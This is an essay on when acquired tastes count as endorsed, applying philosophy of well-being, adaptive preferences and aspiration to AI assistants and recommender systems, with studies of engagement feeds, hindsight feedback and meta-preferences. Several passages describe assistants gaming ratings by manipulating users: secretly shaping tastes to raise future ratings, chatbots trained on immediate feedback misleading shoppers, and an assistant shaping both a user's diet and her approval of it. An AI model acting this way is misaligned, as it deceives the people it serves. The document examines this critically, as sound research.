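Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* summarises one of Rosati's objections to full-information accounts. These accounts seem to identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are themselves part of what motivates her. An informed self that kept the ideal of being easy company would have a reason to let her go on enjoying the cheap wine.

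Gwern's main reply is that Sobel's argument works only if the judge never errs. *Against utilitarianism* also cites Murphy's suggestion that requiring less information could avoid the criticism. For everyday tastes, a modest requirement seems enough. The coffee drinker needs to know what coffee does to her sleep, what it costs and what good decaf tastes like, but she doesn't need to have lived another life, such as a tea merchant's.

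Even modest information doesn't settle Joseph's case. He can learn that his diet is short of iron, but he might take a tablet and go on eating soup. He can also learn that lentils and spinach are cheap, but he couldn't tell from facts like these whether he would enjoy the foods after a few weeks.

### Experience of both options

John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by the preferences of people who know both. According to Sobel, the idea behind this test of competent judges is that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and not for moral reasons, that option does more for her well-being. The coffee drinker qualifies as a judge of coffee and tea because she drank tea for years and still drinks it occasionally.

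Marta does not yet qualify. She has never gone more than two days without a cigarette, so she knows life without smoking mainly as withdrawal. Someone who stopped three years ago would be a better judge. Joseph doesn't qualify either, since he can hardly remember eating anything else.

One could ask other people who have escaped scarcity, but tastes differ so much, even within one culture, that their answers may not apply to him. Other people's experience may also support the old diet. The Indian migrants who kept buying the foods of their home states may have compared them with the local food and preferred their own, or they may never have properly tried the local food.

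Eating an unfamiliar food often enough to judge it fairly may create a taste for it, as it did for the children in the Tiny Tastes trial. Any competent judge's tastes would then already have changed. The same goes for jazz, olives and hot curry. If a judge must first learn to enjoy something, only people who have learned to love a gambling game are competent to judge it.

Those who persist are also a selected group. Suppose 100 people try to learn to like black coffee, 60 of them give up in the first week, and 36 of the remaining 40 come to prefer it to tea. Then 90% of experienced drinkers prefer coffee, but only 36% of everyone who tried are known to have come to prefer it. A recommendation based only on the experienced drinkers would greatly overstate a beginner's chances.

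According to *Acquired Taste*, David Hume thought in 1757 that people could reach a general consensus if they had education and practice as well as natural sensibility. But judges who have all had the same training may agree because of that training.

One test is to have people change their habits in both directions. Suppose 100 people who are used to mild food eat hot food for three months, while 100 people who are used to hot food eat mild food. If most people in both groups then choose hot food, their choice can't simply reflect what they ate last. If most people in each group prefer whatever they have just been eating, the experience has changed their tastes, and their preferences don't show which food is better for them.

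One person can run an equivalent test by taking a long break and then returning. The coffee drinker could spend a month on tea and then a month on coffee, and say at the end of each month which she would rather keep drinking. If she chose coffee both times, her preference couldn't simply reflect her latest habit. Someone like Ruth would give a different answer each time. Experience can't settle her case, although she may still have a view about which habit she would rather have.

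### Origin of the taste

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. He contrasted them with deliberate changes of character. A monk who chooses plain food and trains himself to enjoy it may end up with the same diet as Joseph, but he had other options when he began.

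Some philosophers define self-government partly by a person's history. John Christman developed such an account in 1991 to deal with cases like the hypnotist's. On his account, a person brainwashed into a desire is not autonomous with respect to it, however warmly she approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry that a method of education could leave people unable to question their own attitudes, in which case they would be governed by whoever programmed them.

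Nora Ammann, who studies how AI systems might change human values, calls a change of values legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. The test depends on how someone acquired a taste, so it can give different results for people who love the same music. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz, and goes to concerts until he hears it, meets the standard well. A woman who comes to love jazz because a cult pressured and drugged her does not. Ammann regards a person whose video recommendations gradually turned them into a jazz fan as an unclear case. Nobody forced them to watch, but they never set out to change, and the recommendations may have made it harder to stop and think.

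The coffee drinker's history raises few worries by this standard. Her friends encouraged her, but she could have gone back to tea at any time. Marta's history fails because she started smoking at fifteen when her friends did, and nicotine then made it hard to stop. Joseph's fails because he adjusted to a diet he had no power to change. An assistant that kept a woman from liking olives by leaving them off the shopping list would also fail, because it would have removed the option without telling her.

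But a bad origin can produce a good taste. A father who shouts at his son until he practises the piano treats him badly, but the son may still love Bach at forty and be right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of case as a difficulty for Christman, since a person can endorse a desire without endorsing how someone forced it on her. A taste can also start from a poor motive. *Acquired Taste* describes people who cultivate a taste to look sophisticated, which makes the taste seem inauthentic. But someone who first ordered good wine to impress his boss may now drink it alone with great pleasure.

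Free choices can also lead to bad tastes, as when an adult with plenty of other amusements takes up gambling and comes to need it. A person may have good reasons to give up her freedom to stop. For example, she might tell her assistant to serve olives at the next ten dinners however much she complains, because she knows she would otherwise quit after two.

A taste shouldn't be dismissed just because it formed when someone had few options, since this is so common. Nobody chooses which cuisine to grow up with, and most people become fond of whatever their parents cooked. Treating Joseph's contentment as worthless would be insulting, because he made a hard life bearable and may have learned to enjoy things that richer people overlook. But his history is a reason to re-examine his preference now that he has more options. If he spent two months eating other meals he could afford and then chose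 to go back to bread and soup, scarcity would be a much weaker explanation of his preference. A single free lunch would prove little, since food habits can last for decades after circumstances change.

### People who don't have the taste yet

All four tests become harder to apply when the taste doesn't exist yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and if it also changes what she cares about. Having a child is one of her main examples. Before the child is born, a woman can't estimate how much she will enjoy being a mother, and afterwards she will judge by values she didn't have before. Paul concludes that a person can't base such a choice on a forecast of how it will feel. She can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

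Learning to like olives is a much smaller change, since a woman can try one for a few pence and spit it out. But it raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example, the new dish was worse than the familiar one by her old taste and better by her new one. Her old judgment can be called uninformed because she had never enjoyed the dish, and her new one can be called biased because she has come to enjoy it.

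Agnes Callard thinks a person can cross this gap rationally through aspiration, the process of trying to acquire a value that one does not yet fully grasp. Someone who listens to jazz because she suspects there is more in it than she can hear already has a reason to continue, although she can't yet explain it as a jazz lover would. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person will understand better later. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, she argues that the aspirant looks up to her future self and tries to understand and reach her, rather than designing her.

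Yacek breaks aspiration into four parts. The person senses a value she had missed or misunderstood, recognises how far she is from embracing it, accepts that she will have to change, and resolves to make the value part of her life. The woman who asks for ten olive dinners may have all four, at least in a small way. Someone whose assistant slips olives into her food to raise its own future ratings has none of them, even if she ends up with the same taste.

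Aspiration is therefore a good reason for an assistant to serve food that a person doesn't yet like, but it doesn't guarantee that she will be glad of the result. A woman trying to appreciate contemporary art often has to act as though she already does, and *Acquired Taste* warns that this can end in self-deception. Her first inkling that a taste is worth acquiring may also come from an advertisement. At fifteen, Marta wanted to become a smoker like the older girls she admired. She probably cared more about being like them than about smoking itself, but it would have been hard for her to tell.

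Joseph doesn't aspire to a better diet, because he thinks his diet is fine. If an assistant waits for him to ask for a better one, he may keep the diet that scarcity gave him. The assistant doesn't need evidence of aspiration to suggest a lentil stew, because the suggestion commits him to very little. It would need much better grounds to replace his soup for two months without asking.

### Whether reflection can escape acquired standards

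People acquire the standards they use when they reflect on their tastes. Marta objects to smoking because she cares about her health and wants to see her daughter grow up. Her upbringing helped form the first concern, and becoming a mother gave her the second. If these standards are as much a product of her history as her craving is, siding with them over the craving may seem arbitrary.

Gary Watson raised a problem of this kind for Frankfurt in 1975. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire a person's own, something must make the second-order desire her own too. If that is a third-order desire, it needs a fourth-order desire in turn, and so on. If the series stops, it seems to stop at a desire that nothing endorses.

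Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment, which she makes without reservation and sees no reason to reconsider. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, the absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. Both answers stop the series, but neither helps with Joseph. He feels no restlessness about his diet, as we would expect if he had fully adapted to scarcity.

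A sceptic could turn the regress into an argument against all four tests:

1. Reflection shows that a person endorses a taste only if she also endorses the standards she uses.
2. She acquired those standards from her upbringing and experience, as she acquired the taste.
3. To check the standards, she would need other standards, which she also acquired.
4. So reflection can never show that a taste is more than merely acquired.

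People can approve on reflection of a taste or standard they acquired, so "acquired" and "endorsed" are not opposites. The argument would have more force if they were. If Aristotle is right that good dispositions come from habit, then the history of Marta's concern for her health does not discredit it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly argues that self-government requires the capacity to assess one's values critically. If it required people to be the ultimate source of their values, nobody would have it.

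The first premise also demands too much, because a person can check one thing at a time. The coffee drinker can ask whether coffee is worth an hour of lost sleep while taking for granted that sleep matters. Next month she might ask whether she worries too much about sleep, while taking for granted that she wants to do her job well. She never examines everything at once or reaches a standard that depends on nothing else, but each check could change her mind. Using the same acquired standards, she might approve of her coffee habit, reject her late-night gambling and remain unsure about wine.

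The sceptic is right that these tests are not neutral between people's values. Suppose a monk and a chef both know the facts about a plain diet and have eaten both plain and rich food for years. The monk is glad to prefer plain food, and the chef would hate to prefer it. More information or experience may never make them agree, because they care about different things. A test therefore won't show which diet is better for people in general.

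This loss may not matter much for planning one person's dinners. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. If that intuition is right, we have a reason not to want a neutral test, because it might judge the monk by goals that mean nothing to him. Aristotle would find this too permissive, since he thought people could be wrong about what is worth enjoying even after a lifetime of reflection.

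The regress is a bigger problem when a single process has produced both the taste and the standards used to judge it. Fifteen years of scarcity may have taught Joseph both to like thin soup and to think that wanting more is ungrateful. His approval would then add little evidence beyond the fact that he likes the soup. Alice's approval of her diet is weak evidence for the same reason, because her assistant shaped both. The remedy is to check the taste against concerns that have a different source. For example, Joseph might want enough energy to play football with his grandson, which scarcity didn't teach him to want.

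### Verdicts on the three cases

Adding up passes and failures would be misleading because the tests serve different purposes. A bad origin, for example, is a reason to repeat the other tests under better conditions. Marta's disapproval of her craving is enough to rule out satisfying it, even if she doesn't yet know what life without cigarettes is like. Joseph's approval can't settle his case, because he hasn't yet tried the alternatives.

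| Test | Enjoying coffee | Craving cigarettes | Contentment with a poor diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Passes: she is glad to have the taste | Fails: Marta wants to lose the craving | Passes, but scarcity may have shaped his approval too |
| Information | Passes, as long as she knows how coffee affects her | Fails on Railton's version, but could pass on Brandt's | Unclear: facts about iron don't tell him what other food would be like |
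| Experience | Passes if she still chooses coffee after a month on tea | Unclear until she has gone well beyond withdrawal | Unclear until he has eaten other food for some weeks |
| Origin | Passes: she could have stopped at any time | Fails: she began under pressure, and nicotine made it hard to stop | Fails: he had no other options |
| Overall | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Open until he has tried the alternatives and reconsidered |

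## Measuring endorsement from answers and choices

The coffee drinker and Marta are invented, so we can say that the coffee drinker endorses her taste and Marta rejects hers. An assistant with real users has only their answers and choices as evidence, and most of these concern what people like now, not whether they approve of liking it.

### Stated preferences on Twitter

A simple method is to ask people whether they want more of what a system has shown them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used this method to audit Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the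 ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so engagement did not match stated preference for political tweets.

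Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each person's ten highest. This feed had less anger and made readers feel happier. It was also less hostile, mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some readers may enjoy those attacks and wish they didn't, but we can't distinguish them from readers who approve of their own enjoyment by asking what they want to see.

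The audit covered about two weeks, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed was also drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. For acquired tastes, the timing of the question matters more than these limits. If months of angry tweets had given someone a taste for them, she would probably say she wanted more. Stated preferences can therefore reveal clicks that people regret, but they are little help in identifying a taste that the feed created.

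A platform could train a model to predict these answers and rank posts by the predictions, but few users fill in surveys. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that recommenders that used people's ratings fell out of favour because they predicted behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to drop ratings if the aim is to find where people's behaviour differs from what they want.

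### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what a platform could learn from engagement if it cared only about its users' welfare. They model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. When a woman watches a short video, her impulsive self is hooked with probability p, and she watches the next one automatically. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each video, her reflective self still wants more with probability q.

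A video is worth v on average while her reflective self wants it, and nothing after that. Each video also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she opens the app at all, then on average

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the term with q covers the videos she wanted, and the term with p covers those she watched because she was hooked. With v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of the feed would compare as follows:

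| Feed | p | q | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More hooking | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more hooking | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that counts videos can't tell the more interesting feed from the more hooking one, although the first is worth four times as much to her. If the feed became any more hooking than in the last row, opening the app would leave her worse off, and her reflective self would stop opening it. The platform would see her engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

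Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell such feeds apart. The platform could ask people how many videos they had meant to watch. On both hooking feeds, their answers would average 5. It could also check how often people come back, since longer sessions with fewer visits suggest that the feed is hooking people who would rather stay away. Or it could pause the feed. If many people leave during the pause, impulse was probably keeping them there.

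Satisfaction surveys also help if the platform compares satisfaction between feeds, not just between sessions on the same feed. In the example, satisfaction would fall from 5 to 2 when the platform switched from the original feed to the more hooking one. But if the platform compared only long and short sessions on the more hooking feed, it would find that people got slightly more from the long ones, because the reflective self often stayed interested during those sessions. It could then wrongly conclude that longer sessions are good for people.

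The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences should take priority, much as the digital addiction experiment did. This seems right for someone who keeps eating crisps at a party after she meant to stop, but less clearly right for the woman whose upbringing makes her feel guilty about enjoying coffee.

The model also leaves out any effect of past viewing on how much she values the next video, so it can show that she watches more than she wants to, but not whether the feed has made her want to watch more.

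### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. A system trained on such ratings can earn high ratings by making people optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by showing the judge what happened before asking for a rating.

They tested the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. One language model played the shopper, talked to a chatbot and decided what to buy. It then learned whether the product met the shopper's needs and said which of two such experiences was better. The researchers trained chatbots on these comparisons with standard methods. Other chatbots learned from comparisons made before the outcome was known.

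The judge no longer has to predict the outcome, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making the prediction more optimistic. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

They then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden. People rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

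| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

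Hindsight works well here because learning about a television's resolution doesn't change what the shopper needs. Liang and colleagues assume this in their model, which scores every outcome by one fixed set of preferences. But suppose an assistant persuades a woman who dislikes coffee to drink fifty cups and then asks whether that was good advice. If she has come to love coffee, she will probably say yes. Her answer is better informed than it would have been at the start, but the advice has also changed her tastes. Similarly, a month with a warm chatbot left people more inclined to seek AI companionship.

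When a person's taste is changing, hindsight feedback has the same weakness as final reward, because an assistant could earn high ratings by changing the person who gives them.

Simulation seems to be a partial solution. The assistant could describe the outcome to her before she drinks any coffee, while she still has her original taste. For example, it might tell her that in six months she would look forward to coffee every morning and sleep twenty minutes less. She could judge the lost sleep fairly well from this description, but probably not the pleasure, because projection bias would make it hard for her to imagine enjoying something she dislikes.

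### Preferences about preferences

Another approach is to ask people about the taste itself. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, their term for preferences about preferences. They use "guilty pleasure" for a film that someone enjoys but wishes she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom dishes.

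Someone with a guilty pleasure may be content to keep it, so an assistant shouldn't assume she wants help getting rid of it. People also care how their tastes change. The mushroom hater might be glad to learn to like mushrooms through a cookery course, but furious to discover that his assistant had been hiding them in his sauces.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing someone an item likely to change her preferences. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about content before they watch. A recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred. A user told that she likes 1970s musicals could reply that this isn't really her taste, and the system could then treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

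The proposal is untested, and to ask for consent, the system must predict how each recommendation will change a person, which is hard. Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they admit that a system could influence the meta-preference first, as Alice's assistant did with her worries about her diet, and then get consent to change the preference.

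Meta-preferences also don't fit easily into Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a reward function and a planner. A wish to stop liking coffee is neither an ordinary reward from drinking it nor a mistake in choosing it. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A woman might say no if an assistant asks whether she wants to enjoy coffee less, but yes if it asks whether she wants to stop letting coffee spoil her sleep, even if both would mean the same change for her.

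*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* gives these answers a smaller role. It proposes using what people identify with, and who they wish to become, to refine the welfare rankings that economists derive from choices. The rankings would still rest mainly on the choices. If a woman chooses coffee on some mornings and tea on others in the same circumstances, knowing which kind of drinker she would rather be could help an assistant decide between them.

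People sometimes act on a wish to change their tastes, and those actions are evidence too. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose a worldview that then shapes how they judge their experiences. In choosing, they give some weight to the worldview they have now and some to the one they would adopt. In the rule that Bernheim and colleagues use in their proofs, a person picks the new worldview that maximises

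(1 − λ) × value of her future choices by the new worldview + λ × value of those choices by her current one

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on her current worldview.

We can apply the rule to coffee by treating a taste as a worldview and ignoring the unpleasant cups drunk while acquiring it. Suppose a woman of twenty values tea at 1 and coffee at −2, but would value coffee at 3 if she had the taste for it. If she keeps her current taste, she will drink tea, which is worth 1. If she becomes a coffee lover, she will drink coffee, which is worth 3(1 − λ) − 2λ, or 3 − 5λ. She will choose the new taste if λ is below 0.4.

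If she signs up for a coffee-tasting course, she may therefore give her present dislike less than 40% of the weight. But she may also have signed up to make friends, and an assistant would have to know all three values to draw any conclusion about λ. Even a perfect estimate of λ would only describe how she weighs her present taste against a future one. It would be some guide to how she wants an assistant to weigh them, but she could still regret the way she chose.

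### How asking changes the answer

These methods assume that people already have an answer to report, but a question can easily create one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For the chocolates, the averages were about $21 and $10.

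The students' comparisons were much steadier. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their number. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because people's valuations are consistent with each other even though their general level is arbitrary.

Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain it. In another experiment, 132 people at MIT heard an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents, then had everyone name a price for hearing it again. The 10-cent group demanded 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group demanded 60. In follow-up work, Ariely and colleagues found that, in some cases, people who had sampled an experience still had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

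Attempts to repeat the anchoring experiments have had mixed results, and some found much weaker effects, so the size of the effect on everyday ratings is uncertain. Still, an assistant that asks "Would you give that coffee an 8?" needlessly risks pulling the user's rating toward 8. Asking whether the coffee was better than yesterday's tea would be safer.

People often come to value an option more after they choose it, and Kanwal and Tran note that this happens mostly when the preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. A beginner's taste for coffee is usually both. If an assistant asks her to choose between coffee and tea in her second week of drinking coffee, the choice may help form the taste it was supposed to measure.

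People may also fail to notice when someone alters their answers. In experiments on choice blindness, they choose between two faces or two jams, and the researchers secretly hand them the one they rejected. Many don't notice the switch and go on to explain why they prefer it. Researchers have found the same with answers to political questions. So if an assistant misrecorded a woman's answer and read it back to her, her agreement would be weak evidence that the record was right. Her reasons for enjoying coffee might be equally unreliable, since people can fluently explain a choice they never made.

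### The coffee drinker before, during and after

An assistant could reduce some of these problems by asking the same question at different stages of a taste. For example, it could ask the coffee drinker whether she would rather be someone who enjoys coffee or someone who doesn't, first at twenty, before she has acquired the taste, then at thirty, when she drinks coffee daily, and again after a month without it. Each time, she would also taste a cup and rate it, so that the assistant could record her pleasure separately from her approval.

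| When she answers | Advantage | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Before acquiring the taste | The habit can't have biased her | She has never enjoyed coffee and may not be able to imagine it |
| While she has it | She knows how much pleasure it gives her | She may be defending a habit or dreading a day without caffeine |
| After a month without it | She remembers the pleasure and is past the withdrawal | Her memory may have faded, and she may have got used to tea |

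After a month without coffee, she still differs from the woman she was at twenty, because she knows what good coffee is like and how she slept when she drank it. This knowledge makes her last answer especially useful, but the answer isn't neutral, because ten years of coffee may also have changed what she values in a morning.

A person's rating of the cup can differ from her answer about whether she wants to be a coffee drinker. Ruth, whose enjoyment depends on how much coffee she has had recently, would dislike her first cup after the break. She might still want to be a coffee drinker because she remembers how good the fifth cup is. Nora would enjoy the first cup as much as ever, but she might not want to be a coffee drinker if she has found that she prefers mornings without a queue.

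If the coffee drinker says all three times that she would rather enjoy coffee, her approval doesn't depend on currently having the taste. This is good evidence of endorsement, and better than three identical answers given at thirty. But the three answers could still have a common cause, such as an advertisement that has made her admire coffee drinkers since she was a teenager, or her never having learned what coffee does to her sleep.

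Her answers might also agree only because she remembers her earlier ones. Ariely and colleagues think that people treat an early decision as a precedent and keep later ones consistent with it. To check, researchers could ask some people at all three stages and others at only one. If the two groups give similar average answers at each stage, repeated asking probably made little difference. The researchers would also have to include people who gave up on coffee after a week.

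Many people with an acquired taste would probably say no at first and yes both times afterwards. Their approval came with experience but outlasts the daily habit, which is a reason for an assistant to keep serving the coffee. It is unclear whether experience taught them something about coffee or changed their standards for judging it. Their first answer still matters when the assistant meets another twenty-year-old who dislikes coffee, because she hasn't agreed to be changed.

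If the coffee drinker approves only while she has the habit, the disagreement is harder to interpret. The habit may have clouded her judgment at thirty, or coffee may really be good for her while she drinks it, and a month of tea has made her forget. If her approval returns whenever the habit does, asking again won't settle which answer the assistant should follow. She could hear both answers and decide, but whether she was drinking coffee at the time could affect that decision too.

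## Targets other than the taste itself

If the coffee drinker's answers depend on whether she is currently drinking coffee, an assistant might do better to aim at something more stable than her taste. Researchers have proposed the bodily rewards from which tastes develop, a person's values, or the standards of a good assistant. Others would limit how a system may change people. With any of these approaches, the assistant still has to decide what to bring her in the morning.

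### The reward system beneath tastes

Stigler and Becker assumed that fixed tastes lie beneath changing choices, and the brain's reward system is a biological candidate for them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks whether AI systems should aim at it. He describes a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad while learning what to value. It gives positive values to food, sex and some kinds of company, and negative values to injury and illness. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. A taste for coffee would also be learned, so a woman could gain or lose it while her reward function stayed the same.

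Butlin tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly by it would be good for the person living it. If company is rewarding only when the friendships are real, a high-reward life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but some psychologists think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-reward life would include some of both.

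He also has three reasons for pessimism. First, in the standard theory, reward reaches the learner from outside, but animals have to generate their own reward signals from what they perceive. If those signals are the target, electrodes in the brain could produce a high-reward life. Second, it is unclear how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same thing, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score highly, though many philosophers think such a life would not be good. Third, the brain seems to use several learning systems, and if these have different reward functions, no one has a single reward function for an AI to serve. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* states more confidently that the brain has a reward function, made up of innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. But those drives may not combine into one consistent ranking.

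Even a fixed reward system would not give coffee a fixed value. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, suggest that people have desired internal states, or setpoints, and that reward is progress towards them:

reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance from them after

Suppose a woman wakes up 3 units short of alertness and 4 units short of food. Her distance from her setpoints is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with these two sides, √(3² + 4²) = 5. A coffee that supplies the missing alertness reduces the distance to 4, so its reward is 1. If she has already eaten, the same coffee reduces the distance from 3 to 0, so its reward is 3, even though her setpoints haven't changed.

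Juechems and Summerfield also suggest that people learn new setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. *Value Internalization* (2024) argues that learning must substantially shape what people find rewarding, although much of desire is innate. Butlin's definition excludes anything learned, which makes the target more stable but leaves out much of what adults care about.

Diet might alter the reward system too, but the evidence is mixed. *A short-term, high-caloric diet has prolonged effects on brain insulin action* reports that men who added sweet and fatty snacks to their usual food became less sensitive to rewards and more sensitive to punishments when learning. Both measures were back to normal a week after they stopped. *Food Reward after a Traditional Inuit or a Westernised Diet* compared 44 people in Greenland after four weeks on one of the two diets and found no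 overall difference in preference for sweet or fatty food. The snacks may have changed how strongly rewards affected the men's learning without changing which things they found rewarding.

Even a stable reward system could be the wrong target for an AI to serve. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the state a person pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the reward signal that eating it causes. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes what an artificial agent does without becoming what the agent values. If the same is true of people, a woman who grew fond of her friends because their company is rewarding now cares about the friends themselves, and would not accept an equal amount of reward from strangers instead.

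An assistant that served only bodily reward might give a coffee drinker a caffeine tablet and a warm room instead of her coffee. Knowledge of her bodily needs would be more useful for predicting when she will want coffee, for example after a bad night. The assistant could also use it to notice when coffee is making her ill.

### Values as learned concepts

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) looks for the target in what people have learned from reward. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a learner can expect from that point on. Sotala proposes that people form concepts that group situations in which they have been rewarded. Each concept acquires a positive or negative feeling, which is at least part of how the brain represents the concept's value. People come to value some of these things for their own sake.

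A woman's concept of morning coffee might combine the flavour, the alertness and ten quiet minutes before work. Some of these may have only instrumental value to her and would lose their appeal if the original reward stopped, while those she values intrinsically would keep it. Telling the two apart could help an assistant avoid the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe, of recording that a student enjoys the coffee she drinks for exams.

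Sotala objects to preferences mainly because they leave out a person's reasons, which an assistant needs when circumstances change. In his example, American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. Under that rule every aeroplane flight would have been a trespass, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that people accepted the change because landowners lost little of what they cared about. Similarly, if a doctor tells the coffee drinker to give up caffeine, it helps an assistant little to know that she prefers coffee to tea. An assistant that knows she values the bitterness and the quiet could offer her decaf at the same table.

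These values may outlast a liking for a particular drink, but they can still change. Bauer, Schröder and colleagues (2021), in *Rewarding behavior with a sweet food strengthens its valuation*, gave the same food to two groups of first graders, but only one group had to complete a cognitive task for it. That group valued the food more afterwards. An assistant that brought a woman coffee whenever she finished a piece of work might therefore strengthen the value it was trying to learn.

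Sotala sees allowing values to change as an advantage of his account, because a system could then warn people about choices they will regret and avoid locking in their old values. But if every cup can change the feeling attached to coffee, that feeling is no more stable as a target than the taste is.

He gives a system two ways to deal with this. When it is unsure about a possible future, it can estimate how rewarding the person would find living in that future, and so how much she would come to value it. The system must also judge its own actions by her existing values, so it may not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please unless she would approve. It might estimate that a woman of twenty who dislikes coffee would come to love it, but if she doesn't want anyone to change her tastes, the system would still have to leave her alone. This is a sensible compromise, but giving her present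 values a veto is a decision about whose judgement counts rather than a finding about her brain.

People's values also conflict, and Sotala thinks that the order in which someone considers them could affect how the conflict is resolved. If several resolutions are possible, he would let the system nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided her current values permit this. Suppose she enjoys both instant coffee and expensive beans. Nudging her towards instant would make her easy to please, but she might prefer to develop a more demanding palate. Her permission would also mean less if the system had spent years making her trust it, as with Alice's approval of her diet.

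Sotala's account also has gaps. He focuses on liking because he thinks it is closer than wanting to what people truly value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. His account can represent an addict's wish to quit as a negative feeling about being a drug user, but he says it doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. The account would include both Marta's craving and her objection to it among her values, so the assistant would need another reason to side with the objection.

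### Security, achievement and other general values

Broader values may change less than the feeling attached to one drink. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers, which can conflict with one another:

- short-term wants, such as a craving for coffee at eleven o'clock
- practical goals, such as staying awake to finish a report
- identity, meaning longer commitments such as being someone who doesn't depend on caffeine
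- general values, such as security, achievement and concern for others

Kanwal and Tran describe the general values as relatively persistent. They cite research in which people from different cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions, and work in economics that traces cultural values over long periods. This research shows that certain values recur across large groups. It is weaker evidence that one person will rank achievement above security all their life, because a country's average could stay the same while its citizens' values changed in opposite directions.

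They also cite evidence that values change. Generations differ in their values, apparently in part because they grew up with different levels of economic security. As people age, they tend to give more priority to close relationships and less to novelty. These shifts are probably slower than losing a taste for coffee after a stomach bug, but a system that plans over decades still could not treat values as fixed.

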